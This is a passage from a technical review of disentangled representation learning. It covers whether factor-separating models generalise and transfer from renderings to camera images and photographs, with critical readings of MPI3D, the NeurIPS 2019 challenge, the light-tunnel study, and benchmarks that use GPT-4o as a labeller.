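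They used dSprites, keeping a quarter of its orientations, and the camera recordings in MPI3D. In the main experiments, they trained each model on a random 10% of the images, so all the others were new combinations of factors. They then fitted linear models to predict the factors from the codes of a few labelled training images (500 in the main comparison), and tested how well these linear models worked on the new images.

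On dSprites, raising $\beta$ made the predictions worse, and in most cases the best value was 0, which removes the penalty. Models with higher MIG, DCI, SAP or IRS scores did not generalise better. The latent code was often less useful than the layers just before or after it. This may be partly because those layers are wider, which gives the linear predictor many more numbers to use than the ten in the code.

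The emergent language models generalised more consistently than the VAEs, particularly with few labels. Their best results came from the layer after the message, since a linear model cannot easily use the symbols directly. When Xu and colleagues cut the share of MPI3D images used for training from 10% to 5%, the language model's advantage grew. Fixed-length messages reduced its performance, and choosing the symbols without randomness reduced it further.

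Xu and colleagues withheld combinations at random, so their test is more like the easiest of the three levels in the 2021 study. When 10% of the images are used for training, a withheld image has a 57% chance of having the same sprite in at least one of the eight nearest positions in the training set. The emergent language result therefore doesn't show that such a model could draw or recognise squares on the right after seeing them only on the left.

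Higher disentanglement did not predict success in either this comparison or the 2021 study, although the two measured success differently. Both mainly tested VAEs, so they don't show whether the diffusion and flow-matching models of 2025 and 2026, which reach much higher disentanglement scores, generalise better. Researchers have continued to study the gap between separating factors and combining them, for example in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025).

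### Which factor does a classifier use when all of them work?

When factors are perfectly correlated, a classifier can learn the correct answer from any of them. Scimeca and colleagues trained classifiers on coloured dSprites images with this kind of correlation, and the classifiers relied mostly on colour. The researchers had divided the colours, shapes, sizes and orientations into three groups each. Training images of the first class used the first group of every factor, those of the second class used the second group, and so on, so only 3 of the 81 possible combinations of groups appeared. Position varied at random.

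The test images mixed the groups, for example by giving a shape from the first class a colour from the second. A classifier that used only colour would score 100% if colour defined the correct answer and 33% if any other factor did. A fully connected network and a vision transformer came close to this pattern. ResNet20, a convolutional network, also relied mainly on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the class, size became the main cue.

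Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of each cue. They trained ResNet20 networks of different widths to find the smallest that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that more of the possible parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one.

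A second experiment supports this. Networks that relied on one cue had their weights changed at random and then resumed training on the matched images. Those that had used colour returned to it even after large changes, while those that had used another cue gradually switched to colour as the changes grew. However, reliance on shape survived larger changes than reliance on size, the reverse of their order in the first experiment. Parameter count is also only a rough measure of complexity, and the comparison covers just four cues.

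In the same test on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on images where all the cues agreed, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

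## Do results carry over from renderings to camera recordings?

Researchers trained and scored most of the models described so far on images drawn by a program. Camera recordings also show sensor noise, reflections, uneven light and worn surfaces, none of which are listed as generative factors. Whether a result holds for recordings depends partly on what a researcher tries to transfer.

In *direct transfer*, the researcher trains a model on renderings and applies it unchanged to camera images. The encoder must produce sensible codes for pictures unlike any it was trained on. In *transfer of model choice*, the researcher uses the renderings only to pick a method and its settings, then trains a new model on the camera images. The candidates only need to rank in roughly the same order on renderings as they would on camera images. The researcher scores them using the renderings' labels, so nobody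 has to label the camera images.

A model trained on renderings can fail on camera recordings even when comparing models on renderings correctly identifies which one to train on the recordings. Suppose a beta-VAE trained on renderings has learned to infer a robot arm's angle from the brightness of certain pixels. A brighter lamp in the real room could shift all its codes, but $\beta = 4$ might still be a better setting than $\beta = 1$ for a model trained on recordings from that room.

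### Recording MPI3D

MPI3D allows both tests, because its simple rendering, realistic rendering and camera recording all show the same 1,036,800 scenes. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* describes the set-up, a closed platform with a robot arm in the middle, a rotating table underneath and three cameras at different heights. The arm carries an interchangeable 3D-printed object. Each of the arm's two joints moves through 180 degrees, and turning the table changes the background colour. The other four factors are the object's colour, shape and size and the height of the camera. The paper's text mentions four shapes but lists six (cylinder, hexagonal prism, cube, sphere, pyramid and cone), and only six gives the stated number of images.

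The makers avoided a problem found in dSprites, where squares and ellipses look the same at more than one orientation. All the objects have some rotational symmetry, but the arm never turns them about their axes of symmetry, so every joint position is visible in the image.

The renderings were made from the same design files as the physical platform and printed objects. The realistic version uses ray tracing with three lamps, and its surfaces were tuned by hand to match photographs. At full resolution, only details such as a crack in the floor or the shading on an object distinguish it from the camera recordings. The simple version uses a deliberately cruder model of the scene.

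The recordings are an easy case among real images. Black sheets block other light, three panels light the scene fairly evenly, and each object has a single colour. Each of the three camera heights also has its own camera, so a model could identify the height from any quirk of that camera.

### The 270-model study

MPI3D's creators trained the six VAE methods from the 2019 comparison on each of the three versions, with five settings per method and three random seeds per setting. This gave 90 models per version and 270 in total. They reduced the images to 64 × 64 pixels and gave every model ten latent dimensions.

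Direct transfer worked poorly. All six methods had clearly lower MIG scores on camera images when trained on either kind of rendering than when trained on the camera images themselves. Results on other metrics were similar.

A FactorVAE trained on the simple renderings failed completely to reconstruct the camera images. One trained on the realistic renderings almost always reproduced the background colour, the arm's pose and the camera height correctly, but often changed the object. Camera height and background colour alter the image most, and the arm's position can also alter it a lot, whereas the object covers few pixels. Even without transfer, the best models had trouble separating similar shapes, such as the pyramid and the cone, and similar colours, such as olive and brown. These errors fit the earlier evidence that VAEs encode a factor according to how much it changes the pixels.

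The researchers tested whether models chosen on renderings also do well on camera images. They picked the method and settings that scored best on renderings under a randomly chosen metric, then calculated how often this choice beat a randomly chosen model on camera images, again with a random metric and seed. Choices made on the realistic renderings won 72% of the time and choices made on the simple renderings won 78%, compared with the 50% expected if the choice were no better than random.

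These figures are much higher than the 52.7% that Locatello and colleagues found when both the dataset and the metric changed, probably because the three versions of MPI3D share the same scene and factors. The result therefore supports choosing a model on renderings made to match a particular real set-up. It doesn't show that scores on dSprites or 3D Shapes help to choose a model for camera recordings.

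The exact percentages are uncertain because each setting was run with only three seeds. An average over three runs still has 58% of the spread of single runs ($1/\sqrt{3}$), and in the 2019 comparison the seed accounted for about 41% of the variance in scores, so a setting could easily have come first by luck. Each metric also picks one winner per version, so each percentage depends on a handful of chosen models. The simple renderings seemed to be the better guide, which surprised the researchers, but a gap of six percentage points is too small to establish this. The general finding is more secure than the ranking of the two renderings, because both figures are well above 50% and models' DCI disentanglement scores were also strongly correlated across the three versions.

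The random competitor could be any of the 30 combinations of method and setting, including some that no careful researcher would use. Beating it 78% of the time may mostly mean avoiding bad settings, and doesn't show that researchers can use renderings to pick the best of several good ones.

### The NeurIPS 2019 disentanglement challenge

A public competition held alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave more evidence later the same year. The organisers' description on the contest website AIcrowd, *neurips 2019 disentanglement challenge*, describes two stages, the first on transfer from simulation to the real world and the second on more complicated physical objects.

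Contestants submitted code that trained a model on the organisers' server, so the competition mainly tested whether a choice of model carries over from one kind of image to another. In the first stage, contestants could develop their methods on the simple renderings. The public leaderboard used the realistic renderings, and the private leaderboard used camera images. According to AIcrowd's *announcement start of round 2*, the organisers released the realistic renderings for the second stage and scored all entries on camera images.

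The clearest comparison comes from Seitzer's entry, which finished second in the first stage (Seitzer, 2020, *NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge*). He ran each image through a network that had learned to classify ordinary photographs, condensed its output to 512 numbers, and trained a beta-VAE to compress and rebuild those numbers instead of the image's pixels. For the second stage, Seitzer, Foltyn and Kemeth (2020, in a second report of the same title) also trained the photograph network to predict the seven factors, using labelled images from both rendered versions of MPI3D. The table shows the scores of the best entries.

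| Metric | Stage 1: realistic renderings | Stage 1: camera images | Stage 2: camera images | Stage 2: camera images of harder objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | 0.848 | 0.792 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.536 | 0.527 | 0.809 | 0.589 |
| SAP | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.223 | 0.192 |
| MIG | 0.347 | 0.292 | 0.297 | 0.268 |
| IRS | 0.598 | 0.623 | 0.547 | 0.447 |

In the first stage, four of the five scores were slightly lower on camera images than on realistic renderings. IRS rose, but it is a poor guide here because, as Seitzer notes, it can be high even when training has collapsed and the code contains almost no information. Among the 35 entries, his average rank over the five metrics was 6.6 on the renderings and 5.8 on the camera images, so his method did about as well against its competitors on both. Some of the drop in scores may come from selection, since contestants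 could see their results on the renderings while they improved their entries.

The second-stage entry combines the two kinds of transfer. The photograph network transferred directly, since it learned the factors from renderings and then processed camera images without further training. The VAE that follows it was trained from scratch on the network's output. The FactorVAE score rose from 0.792 to 0.992 and DCI disentanglement from 0.527 to 0.809, so training on labelled renderings clearly helped on camera images of the same objects. MIG hardly changed, perhaps because the code, which had 16 dimensions for seven factors, still spread some factors over several dimensions.

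All five scores fell on the harder objects, with DCI disentanglement falling by 0.22. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that the cause could be kinds of object that were missing from the labelled renderings. If so, labels from renderings help most when the renderings show the objects that the camera will record. The method needs a labelled simulation of the real scene, so its results don't show that unsupervised learning works on camera images.

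Qiao, Li and colleagues (2019) took almost the opposite approach. Their paper, *Disentanglement Challenge*, reports first place with an ordinary FactorVAE that they made larger and trained for longer. In the first stage, increasing training from 30,000 to 1,000,000 steps raised DCI disentanglement from 0.139 to 0.523 and MIG from 0.059 to 0.389. The DCI gain was much larger than the differences between penalties, which had been the main subject of research. The MPI3D study had stopped at 300,000 steps, so some of its models might have improved with more training.

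In Qiao and colleagues' second-stage results on camera images, increasing the code from 256 to 3,072 latent dimensions raised DCI disentanglement from 0.579 to 0.668 but lowered MIG from 0.417 to 0.012. The rise in DCI may only reflect the score's bias towards large codes. They give one score per configuration, so the effect of the seed is unknown.

The metrics also rank the top two entries differently on the final private leaderboard of AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019 : Disentanglement Challenge*. The top entry had a FactorVAE score of 0.658 and a MIG of 0.392. The second-place entry, from Seitzer and colleagues, had a higher FactorVAE score (0.893) but a lower MIG (0.268).

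### A simulated and a real robot finger

The MPI3D study did not establish whether direct transfer failed because the models were poorly disentangled to begin with. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, using models that separated the factors almost perfectly in simulation.

The scenes show a robot finger with three joints next to a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. The seven factors are the three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. The finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, so some combinations are impossible and the factors are not fully independent. Of the roughly 1.52 billion possible combinations, the dataset contains one million as realistic renderings at 128 × 128 pixels. The researchers also took 1,809 labelled camera images of the real robot from the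 same viewpoint.

The network from the 2019 comparison was too small for these images. None of the models that used it captured all seven factors, and the cube's rotation and the lowest joint were the hardest to capture because they change few pixels. Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 beta-VAEs with a much deeper network, using ten seeds for each of 108 configurations. Half the models learned from separate images and half from pairs that differed in one factor. Only the models trained on pairs became highly disentangled, and 29% of them had a DCI score above 0.99.

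The researchers then trained predictors to read the factors from the codes of simulated images, and tested the predictors in three situations:

| Test images | Had the encoder trained on such images? | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with cube colours new to the predictor | Yes | Strong with boosted trees, mild with neural networks |
| Simulated, with cube colours new to the encoder as well | No | Weaker, but noticeable with boosted trees |
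| Camera images of the real robot | No | Minor at best |

According to the paper's abstract, disentanglement predicts performance on unfamiliar data well. That applies to the first row, where the data is new only to the predictor. If the encoder has been trained on blue cubes and gives colour its own dimension, a predictor trained on red cubes can ignore that dimension and still find a blue cube's position. On camera images, the encoder may encode the wrong values, and separating the dimensions does not correct them.

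Adding random noise to the training images clearly reduced errors on the camera images and on the new cube colours, but made no difference on images like those the encoder had trained on. The researchers did this for half the models, using fine noise in every pixel and smooth patches of lighter and darker grey. The models trained with noise located the real cube with an average error below 5% of its range in each direction, without having trained on any camera images.

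So direct transfer can succeed for some factors, although disentanglement contributed little to it. However, the researchers had looked at the real images and shaped the grey patches in the noise to resemble their uneven lighting. Accuracy also varied widely between factors, so a good result for the cube's position doesn't imply one for its rotation. The study trained no VAEs on the camera images, so it provides no evidence on whether model choices carry over from renderings.

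*Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Disentanglement-based Reachability Planning* (2023) used a compromise between the two kinds of transfer. A robot arm learned in simulation to push a puck to a target, working from a disentangled code. For the real arm, the researchers trained a new encoder on 500 camera images and fitted a linear map between the real and simulated codes, using images with matching positions. They reused the pushing policy unchanged. The real arm reached its target in 23 of 30 attempts (76.67%). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%, and the figure alone doesn't show how much disentanglement contributed.

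### The light tunnel

The results on MPI3D suggest that a method that works on matched renderings will usually work on camera images too, once it has trained on camera images. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) reports an exception for *causal representation learning*, which tries to recover factors that influence one another and, in some versions, the pattern of influences.

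Their apparatus is a closed tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Between them stand two polarisers, filters that pass light vibrating in one direction, each on a rotating frame. The five factors are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the polarisers. A computer sets all five, so the true values are known. The brightness of the image is proportional to

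$$\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \beta_0$$

where $\beta_0$ is a small constant for the light that leaks through even when the polarisers are crossed. Turning both polarisers by the same angle leaves this brightness unchanged. Their separate positions show only in reflections off the frames, which form a halo around the edge of the picture.

The images are still much simpler than the computer-game scenes and robot renderings on which researchers often test such methods. A small neural network can imitate these simpler images convincingly, and Gamella and colleagues used one as a simulator. They made a synthetic copy of each real dataset, using the same inputs, and then trained three methods from scratch on each version, with five random initialisations.

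The first method, contrastive causal representation learning, compares images taken under normal conditions with images taken after an experimenter has shifted one factor. Trained on 60,000 images, it had an MCC of 0.891 on the synthetic copy but only 0.285 on the real images. The pattern of influences it reconstructed contained an average of 2.0 errors for the synthetic images and 7.6 for the real ones. For the real images, the pattern also differed greatly between initialisations.

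The other two methods performed poorly even on the synthetic data. The multiview method is designed to recover factors shared by two kinds of measurement. It recovered the lamp's colours from the images and the light sensors, but it could not recover the polariser angles from the images, even with a sensor that measured each angle almost directly. CITRIS, which learns from sequences labelled with the factor an experimenter has changed, failed on both synthetic and real data. Its $R^2$ for predicting each factor from the part of the code assigned to that factor averaged 0.120 on synthetic data and 0.092 on real data, where 1 would be perfect.

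A small network trained with labels predicted the five factors in new images from the first two experiments with an $R^2$ of 0.976. When trained with labels, the multiview method's own image encoder reached 0.993 on the polariser angles. The factors were therefore visible in the images, so invisibility can't explain why the methods failed to find them, as it partly can for the rotated squares in dSprites.

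### Camera noise

In the simulator, as in dSprites, the factor values determine every pixel, but two photographs taken in the tunnel with identical settings differ. The lamp switches on and off 2,000 times a second to control brightness, which interacts with the camera's light detectors in a complicated way, and the sensor adds noise. The strength of this noise relative to the picture changes with the polariser angles, so it isn't a fixed amount of randomness added to a clean image.

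The contrastive method's experiments and code assume that each setting of the factors produces exactly one image. Noise is the main difference between the two versions of the data, so Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to it. They suggest that the method has to detect an experimenter's changes in the code, and that noise may make this too hard.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate noise completely, because the simulator is a trained network and its images could differ from the real ones in other small ways. Adding realistic noise to the synthetic images in steps would test the explanation directly. If the MCC fell from 0.891 towards 0.285 as the noise approached the camera's level, noise would account for most of the difference.

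The noise might also explain why MPI3D's camera images hurt results less. A VAE's decoder only assigns probabilities to pixel values, so it can leave some variation unexplained, while the contrastive method, at least as implemented, does not allow for this. But the experiments also differ in their factors, lighting and metrics, among other things, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

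### Why only failure is informative

Gamella and colleagues describe the tunnel as a sanity check. Its physics is well understood, its images are simple, and the researchers generated the factors to fit each method's assumptions. A general-purpose method that fails under these conditions will probably fail on harder real systems too. A method that succeeds may still fail elsewhere, because most real scenes have more factors, objects that hide one another and uncontrolled light. A computer program also sets the influences among the factors, such as the effect of the red light on the green, so success would not show whether a method's assumptions about causes hold in nature.

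If a method does well on the synthetic copy but badly on the real images, something about the real images is probably responsible. Two of the three methods failed on both, which could be due to the network, the training procedure or too little data. Gamella and colleagues used the original code where they could, reproduced earlier synthetic results, searched widely over settings and consulted the methods' developers, but could not rule out these causes. They also left out a step that CITRIS originally used to select models, because that step requires the true factor values. The test therefore measures what a practitioner would get from the available software, and a better implementation of the same idea might do better.

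### Later uses of the tunnel

Later papers that use the tunnel seem to have turned to other tasks, and the original challenge of recovering its factors from unlabeled images appears to remain open. *CDFM* (2026) comes closest to succeeding at direct transfer. Its model was trained only on synthetic data to infer which variables influence which, and the paper reports strong results on real measurements from the tunnel. But the model receives the measured variables as a table of numbers, so it doesn't have to recover the factors from images.

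*CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the tunnel's simulator in a way that resembles transfer of model choice. The researchers compared seven combinations of background data in simulation and settled on the best one before applying it to real sensor readings, to predict how the red light affects a light sensor. They describe this as one case from an exploratory study. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) does use the tunnel's images, but trains linear probes with labels on CLIP's representation.

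New methods for recovering causal factors still rely heavily on simulation. *CausalVerse* (2025) is a benchmark of detailed simulated scenes, which makes the images more realistic while keeping the true factors known, but it can't reproduce camera noise that its makers didn't anticipate.

Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, recovered the six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from rendered images without using labels in training. For four of the joints, the error was between those of a supervised method trained with 1% and with 5% of the labels, and for the other two it was slightly below the 5% result. They used another 1,000 labelled samples to convert the code into angles before measuring the error. The method had difficulty recovering the angle of a joint that the simulated camera could not see properly, so the researchers had to add a second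 viewpoint. They list the lack of real data as a limitation and write that the field needs to start using real data.

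## Do results carry over to ordinary photographs?

A computer set and logged the factors for MPI3D's robot arm and for the light tunnel, so researchers could score models on camera images as strictly as on renderings. Ordinary photographs of faces or streets have no such log, so researchers judge a code by partial labels, decoded images or its usefulness for another task. Each of these methods can overstate or understate how disentangled the code is.

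CelebA labels only some of the factors that vary in its photographs of faces, so no label-based score can detect when a latent dimension mixes a labelled factor with an unlabelled one. For example, CelebA labels smiling but not the direction of the light, so a dimension that mixes the two gets the same score as one that encodes only the smile. CelebA's attributes are also yes-or-no, so a faint smile and a broad grin get the same label.

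In a latent traversal, the viewer names a change after seeing it, usually from a few starting images. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* warns that cherry-picked traversals can mislead, especially when there are many attributes, and recommends using traversals only to supplement scores. Blur can also hide entanglement. If a dimension changes both the smile and the wrinkles, but the decoder can't reproduce wrinkles, the viewer sees only the smile change.

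A predictor can combine the dimensions of an entangled code, so downstream tasks mainly test whether the code contains the relevant information. Limiting the predictor to one dimension gives a stricter test of disentanglement, and the largest transfer study on photographed objects does this.

### From drawn shapes to photographed objects

Dapueto and colleagues trained Ada-GVAE, which learns from pairs of images, on datasets with known factors, using pairs that differed in exactly one factor. For every source dataset they trained 20 models (ten seeds at each of two values of $\beta$) and applied the encoders to a different target dataset. They then fine-tuned the models on the target images for 50,000 steps without labels. Before and after fine-tuning, they used boosted trees to predict each labelled factor of the target, once from the whole code and once from the single dimension that OMES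 matched most strongly to that factor.

Transfer was unreliable even between synthetic datasets. When encoders trained on dSprites processed the coloured version, the trees identified the correct one of 32 horizontal positions in 76.3% of images. With random noise in the background, this fell to 17.8%, although a person would still find the sprite easily. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the noisy images to 45.7%.

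One photographic target was Coil100, which has 7,200 colour photographs of 100 objects on a turntable against a black background. Dapueto and colleagues digitally rotated and rescaled each photograph, which gave over a million images with four independent factors. The other target, RGB-D Objects, shows household objects filmed on a turntable from several camera heights, with clutter and partly hidden objects. Dapueto and colleagues used one object from each of 51 categories, about 35,000 images. The lighting and background also vary, but these changes are unlabelled.

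The table gives average accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Source and target | Factor (accuracy by chance) | Whole code: before → after | One dimension: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color-dSprites to Coil100 | Object (1%) | 23.3% → 44.2% | 13.4% → 13.5% |
| | Turntable angle (1.4%) | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.5% → 1.4% |
| | Rotation in the image (5.6%) | 34.6% → 47.8% | 11.5% → 13.4% |
| | Size (11.1%) | 38.6% → 46.2% | 33.2% → 30.0% |
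| 3D Shapes to Coil100 | Object (1%) | 16.6% → 41.5% | 6.2% → 10.8% |
| | Turntable angle (1.4%) | 1.5% → 1.6% | 1.4% → 1.4% |
| | Rotation in the image (5.6%) | 17.7% → 44.6% | 9.7% → 14.2% |
| | Size (11.1%) | 32.5% → 44.9% | 23.5% → 27.1% |
| Color-dSprites to RGB-D Objects | Category (2%) | 86.4% → 88.9% | 36.7% → 38.3% |
| | Camera height (25%) | 63.7% → 65.0% | 48.6% → 47.8% |
| | Turntable angle (0.4%) | 0.3% → 0.3% | 0.2% → 0.3% |

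The chance figures are based on the counts in the paper's results. The paper's description of the data swaps the counts for rotation and size and gives three camera heights instead of four.

Explicitness carried over best. Before any fine-tuning, the trees predicted every factor except the turntable angle well above chance. They predicted category with 86.4% accuracy, but each category contains only one object, and colour alone may identify many of them. The main results don't include an untrained encoder for comparison, and untrained networks did as well as trained ones in some of the linear-probe tests, so it isn't clear how much of this accuracy comes from training on sprites.

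Compactness mostly did not carry over to photographs. When the trees could use only one dimension, accuracy on category fell from 86.4% to 36.7%. The exception was size on Coil100, where accuracy was 33.2% with one dimension and 38.6% with the whole code. Dapueto and colleagues added two factors by computer, size and rotation in the image, and sprites vary in both. Accuracy on the turntable angle, which changed as the object turned in front of the camera, stayed at chance.

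Dapueto and colleagues attribute the turntable-angle result to the lack of depth in flat sprites. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on 3D Shapes did not help, and neither did training on silhouettes of the Coil100 objects themselves, with pairs that differed in turntable angle (1.6%). Another likely reason is that the angle label has no common meaning across objects. Zero degrees is whichever way an object faced when someone put it on the turntable, so 90 degrees may show the handle of one mug and the back of another. Some objects, such as a plain tin, look the same at every angle.

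Modularity was also low. DCI disentanglement was 0.429 when encoders moved from dSprites to its coloured version, but only 0.104 when they moved from coloured sprites to Coil100 and 0.078 when they moved from coloured sprites to RGB-D Objects. The modularity part of OMES was about 0.35 on RGB-D Objects for every source dataset, close to the lowest possible average of 0.33. With three factors, a dimension gets this minimum score when it responds fully to all of them, because it then differs from the ideal pattern in two places out of three (1 − 2/3 = 0.33). The metric may be partly responsible for the low scores, since OMES has difficulty with unlabelled variation such as the changing backgrounds.

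Fine-tuning improved the average accuracy from the whole code on every photographic target, but it lowered disentanglement in some cases. On RGB-D Objects, DCI disentanglement fell from 0.078 to 0.055 for the encoders trained on coloured sprites. For encoders trained on the Coil100 silhouettes and moved to the colour photographs, it fell from 0.104 to 0.051. These scores don't fully support Dapueto and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning is almost always beneficial and never harmful.

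Training on photographs worked no better than training on drawings. Encoders trained on Coil100 averaged 48.3% on the factors of RGB-D Objects, compared with 50.1% for those trained on coloured sprites. Dapueto and colleagues conclude that the source and target datasets need similar factors with similar ranges of values, but they don't yet have a way to measure that similarity.

### Natural movement

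Video can also help make controlled datasets more realistic. Ada-GVAE needs pairs of images in which some factors stay exactly the same, but in real scenes every factor may change a little. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2021) measured how the positions and sizes of segmented objects change between frames of natural video, and found that most changes were small, with occasional large jumps.

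Their model, SlowVAE, builds this pattern into its assumptions about how a code changes over time. In simplified form, the probability of moving from one code to the next is

$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) \propto \prod_i \exp\left(-\lambda\,|z_{t,i} - z_{t-1,i}|\right)$$

so the training penalty for a change is proportional to the sum of the absolute changes in the latent dimensions. If an object moves one unit sideways and its size stays the same, a disentangled code changes by 1 in one dimension. The code rotated by 45 degrees changes by 0.71 in each of two, for a total of 1.41, so the penalty favours the disentangled code. With a normal distribution, the penalty would depend on the squared changes, and both codes would have a total of 1.

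The preference reverses when both factors change by one unit at once, because the disentangled code then has a total of 2 and the rotated code 1.41. The method therefore depends on large changes rarely coinciding. This is plausible for many objects, but not for a car driving towards the camera, whose size and position change together. Klindt and colleagues prove that a model with sparse changes of this kind can recover the factors under idealised conditions.

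The SlowVAE paper also introduced two datasets to test its idea. Natural Sprites uses drawn sprites whose movements come from real video, and KITTI Masks uses silhouettes of pedestrians cut out of street scenes filmed from a car. SlowVAE reportedly transferred to both. Both datasets have natural movement, and the pedestrians have real outlines, but neither dataset has the light, texture or background of a photograph. In KITTI Masks, the "true" position and size also come from the silhouette, and no label records the pedestrian's posture.

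SlowVAE did worse on Zietlow and colleagues' altered version of 3D Shapes, which showed that information about movement can't make up for every change in the images.

### A benchmark of sequences with several factors

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* compares six methods on sequences in which some factors stay fixed and others change. Four of its six datasets are video: cartoon characters (Sprites), moving versions of 3D Shapes, and two moving versions of dSprites. The fifth, dMelodies-WAV, contains synthesised melodies. The only real-world dataset with scores is a record of air quality in Beijing, with 13 measurements for each hour of a day.

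Three of the methods are sequence versions of familiar models: a VAE, a beta-VAE and a sparse autoencoder. MGP-VAE uses random curves, called Gaussian processes, to describe how latent dimensions change over time. The last two, SKD and the benchmark's own SSM-SKD, encode each frame and look for a matrix $\mathcal{K}$ that predicts the next frame's code from the current one:

$$z_{t+1} \approx z_t\,\mathcal{K}$$

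Some directions in the code stay unchanged when multiplied by this matrix (their eigenvalue is 1) and hold static properties such as hair colour. The other directions hold the movement. SKD fits one matrix to a whole batch of sequences and allows several static directions. SSM-SKD fits a matrix to each sequence and allows only one static direction, then uses the coordinates of the static part as the code for the static factors.

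Each score in the table averages all the metrics that apply to the dataset (up to ten), including DCI and swap tests. In one swap test, the experimenter keeps the dimensions assigned to hair colour, replaces all the others and decodes the result. A classifier then checks whether the hair colour stayed the same while the other factors changed.

| Dataset | Sparse autoencoder | VAE | beta-VAE | MGP-VAE | SKD | SSM-SKD |
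|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| dSprites, moving size and angle | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| dSprites, moving position | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| dMelodies-WAV | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Beijing air quality | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

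SSM-SKD scored highest or tied for highest on every dataset. However, a middling score can still mean failure. On dMelodies-WAV, four methods had exactly the same swap score, 0.63, with no variation between five evaluation runs, which is probably what a model scores when its swaps have no effect that the classifier can detect. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that the swap score is biased upwards. The published error margins, mostly below 0.005, come from repeated evaluation, so they probably leave out the larger differences between training runs.

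The low scores on air quality may reflect the labels rather than a failure of the methods. The five labels are the station, year, month, day of the month and season. The season follows from the month, so the labels can't be independent, and a day's pollution could hardly show whether it was the 12th or the 13th. The labels are convenient, but some aren't factors that produced the data.

The paper's main evidence for its claim that current methods fail to recover meaningful factors from real-world data is another experiment. The researchers trained SSM-SKD on 153,386 sequences of ten small face images from VoxCelebOne, a collection of YouTube interviews. They show two examples, their reconstructions, and the result of swapping sex between them. The images are blurry, and the background changes along with the face.

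This experiment has no scores and shows pictures from only one model. The researchers say the other methods have similar limitations, mostly because all the methods share an autoencoder design, and suggest trying diffusion models or GANs. The failure is easy to see in the pictures, but two examples don't show how often it happens or which factors the code still separates.

### A vision-language model as labeller and judge

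To compute scores on such videos, the benchmark uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a vision-language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. GPT-4o compares many pairs of samples and describes how they differ, and a language model groups these descriptions into factors. GPT-4o then proposes a list of values for each factor and picks one for every sample. In the swap tests, it can also replace the classifier that judges decoded images.

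For VoxCelebOne, this process found six factors: background colour, hair style, hair colour, sex, lighting and shirt colour. The researchers added age group, skin colour, glasses, facial hair and earrings by hand. The full list omits head pose, facial expression and mouth movement, which are most of what changes when a person talks, but it includes shirt colour as a factor that changes during a sequence.

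Some of the values also overlap. The options for hair style include "short" and "wavy", and those for hair colour include "black" and "dark". Someone with short, wavy hair fits two of the style options, so a correct description can count as an error.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 100 samples. Accuracy was 1.00 for sex, 0.99 for glasses, 0.84 for hair colour, 0.72 for lighting, 0.65 for age group and 0.63 for shirt colour. With only 100 samples, the true accuracy for shirt colour could plausibly be from about 0.53 to 0.72. Accuracy can also be high because one value is very common, as would happen for glasses if few speakers wore them.

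Labeling errors can lower the score a lot even when the code is good. The researchers tested this on Sprites and 3D Shapes by replacing the true labels with GPT-4o's. SSM-SKD's DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.89 to 0.43 on Sprites and from 0.92 to 0.49 on 3D Shapes. A researcher who saw only the lower scores might conclude that the model had failed.

Random labelling mistakes make a factor harder to predict from any code. Systematic mistakes can also make a code look entangled when it isn't. If the labeller tends to label hair as black when the light is dim, the dimension for lighting helps predict the hair label, and a modular code scores lower. Using the same model as labeller and judge can hide such a mistake, because the model makes it in both roles.

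The order of the methods was more stable than their scores. The researchers averaged four metrics and reported almost perfect agreement between rankings from true labels and from GPT-4o's labels. Averages calculated from the published scores give the same order on Sprites and a rank correlation of 0.83 on 3D Shapes. The order can change more on single metrics. For example, SKD ranked last of the six methods on DCI disentanglement for 3D Shapes with true labels, but third with GPT-4o's. The test used drawn images, so it doesn't show how stable the rankings would be on faces. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer errors.

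### Diffusion models and pretrained features on photographs

Some recent papers report better disentanglement on photographs. In *Denoising Multi-β VAE*, Uppal, Takida and colleagues (2025) trained one VAE over a range of penalty strengths, with the strength as an additional input. A strong penalty should give a more disentangled code but blurry images, so they trained a diffusion model to turn codes produced under a strong penalty into the more detailed codes produced under a weak one, which decode into sharp images.

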